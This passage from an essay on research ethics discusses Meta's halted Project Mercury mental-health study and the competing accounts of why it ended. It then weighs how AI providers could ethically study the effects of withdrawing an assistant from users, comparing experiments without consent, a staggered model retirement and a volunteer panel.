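According to the plaintiffs, Meta then halted the project and never published the results, on the grounds that negative media coverage had biased participants' answers. Their lawyers quote Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asking whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. They also quote a researcher who thought the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and an employee who feared that Meta would look like a tobacco company hiding what it knew.

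Meta disputes this account. In Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), company spokesman Andy Stone says Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs rely on "cherry-picked quotes." According to Fast Company, he said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects," in which people feel better because they expect to. The underlying documents were not public at the time. In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the court later refused to decide one district's case in the companies' favor without a trial, but the ruling does not establish that the plaintiffs' account is true.

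Stone's scientific objection is reasonable, but researchers can reduce the problem, as the 2020 experiments did with the control group's week off, and publish the result with a warning. The small improvement in mood that Allcott and colleagues found supports the direction of the pilot's results on depression and anxiety, but does not show that the pilot measured the size of the effect correctly. The published index did not include loneliness or social comparison.

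Meta had two similar experiments under way in 2020. It had given up the right to block one of them, and the results appeared in journals. The public learned about the other, Project Mercury, through a lawsuit. Even if Meta had good reasons to stop the project, outsiders could not check them at the time.

A duty to publish could discourage companies from studying harm, since those that don't study it would have nothing to disclose. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst testified against releasing the company's user research, saying others would misrepresent it. Regulators could avoid this disincentive by requiring large providers to support independent experiments. Providers would supply usage records with participants' consent, while outside researchers would register the plan, hold the survey data and publish whatever they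 found.

### Experiments without specific consent

An AI company could run a withdrawal experiment by blocking its assistant for a random group of users without asking them. Nobody would have to volunteer, so the experiment would avoid much of the selection bias that affects trials with paid participants. Users who did not know about the experiment would also have less reason to give the answers they thought researchers wanted. A large provider could easily find the 17,400 people per group needed to detect an effect of 0.03 SD.

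Companies already change their assistants without asking each user. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. If a company may impose a change on everyone and would make it anyway, it may also impose it on a random half of users and learn from the comparison. This does not justify taking away an assistant solely for research, because those users would otherwise have kept it.

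The scientific advantage is also smaller than it seems. The company's records would show messages and logins, but not loneliness, unaided skill or trust in false claims. Researchers would need surveys to measure those, and many users would not respond. Some users would switch to a competitor's assistant, where the company could not observe them.

The harm would grow with the number of people who lost the assistant. If one user in a thousand had a serious crisis as a result, withdrawing it from 17,400 people would cause about 17 crises. Researchers would not have screened these people or arranged other help for them. The likely gain in knowledge does not justify that risk when researchers could recruit volunteers instead.

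Providers could still run useful experiments that leave nobody worse off than under the company's existing plans. OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o. It could have given everyone those two weeks, let a randomly chosen group keep the model for another month, and invited both groups to answer surveys. Comparing the groups would show the effect of losing a particular model while keeping ChatGPT. That effect matters to people who are attached to the model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of losing access to all assistants.

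For a full withdrawal, a provider could ask users to join a standing panel. Members would agree that they might lose access for up to two weeks at some point in the next six months, and could restore it with one click. They could not volunteer only for a quiet week, so the results would better reflect what happens when people need the assistant. The panel would still leave out people who refused to join, and the estimate would be less precise because some members would restore access immediately.
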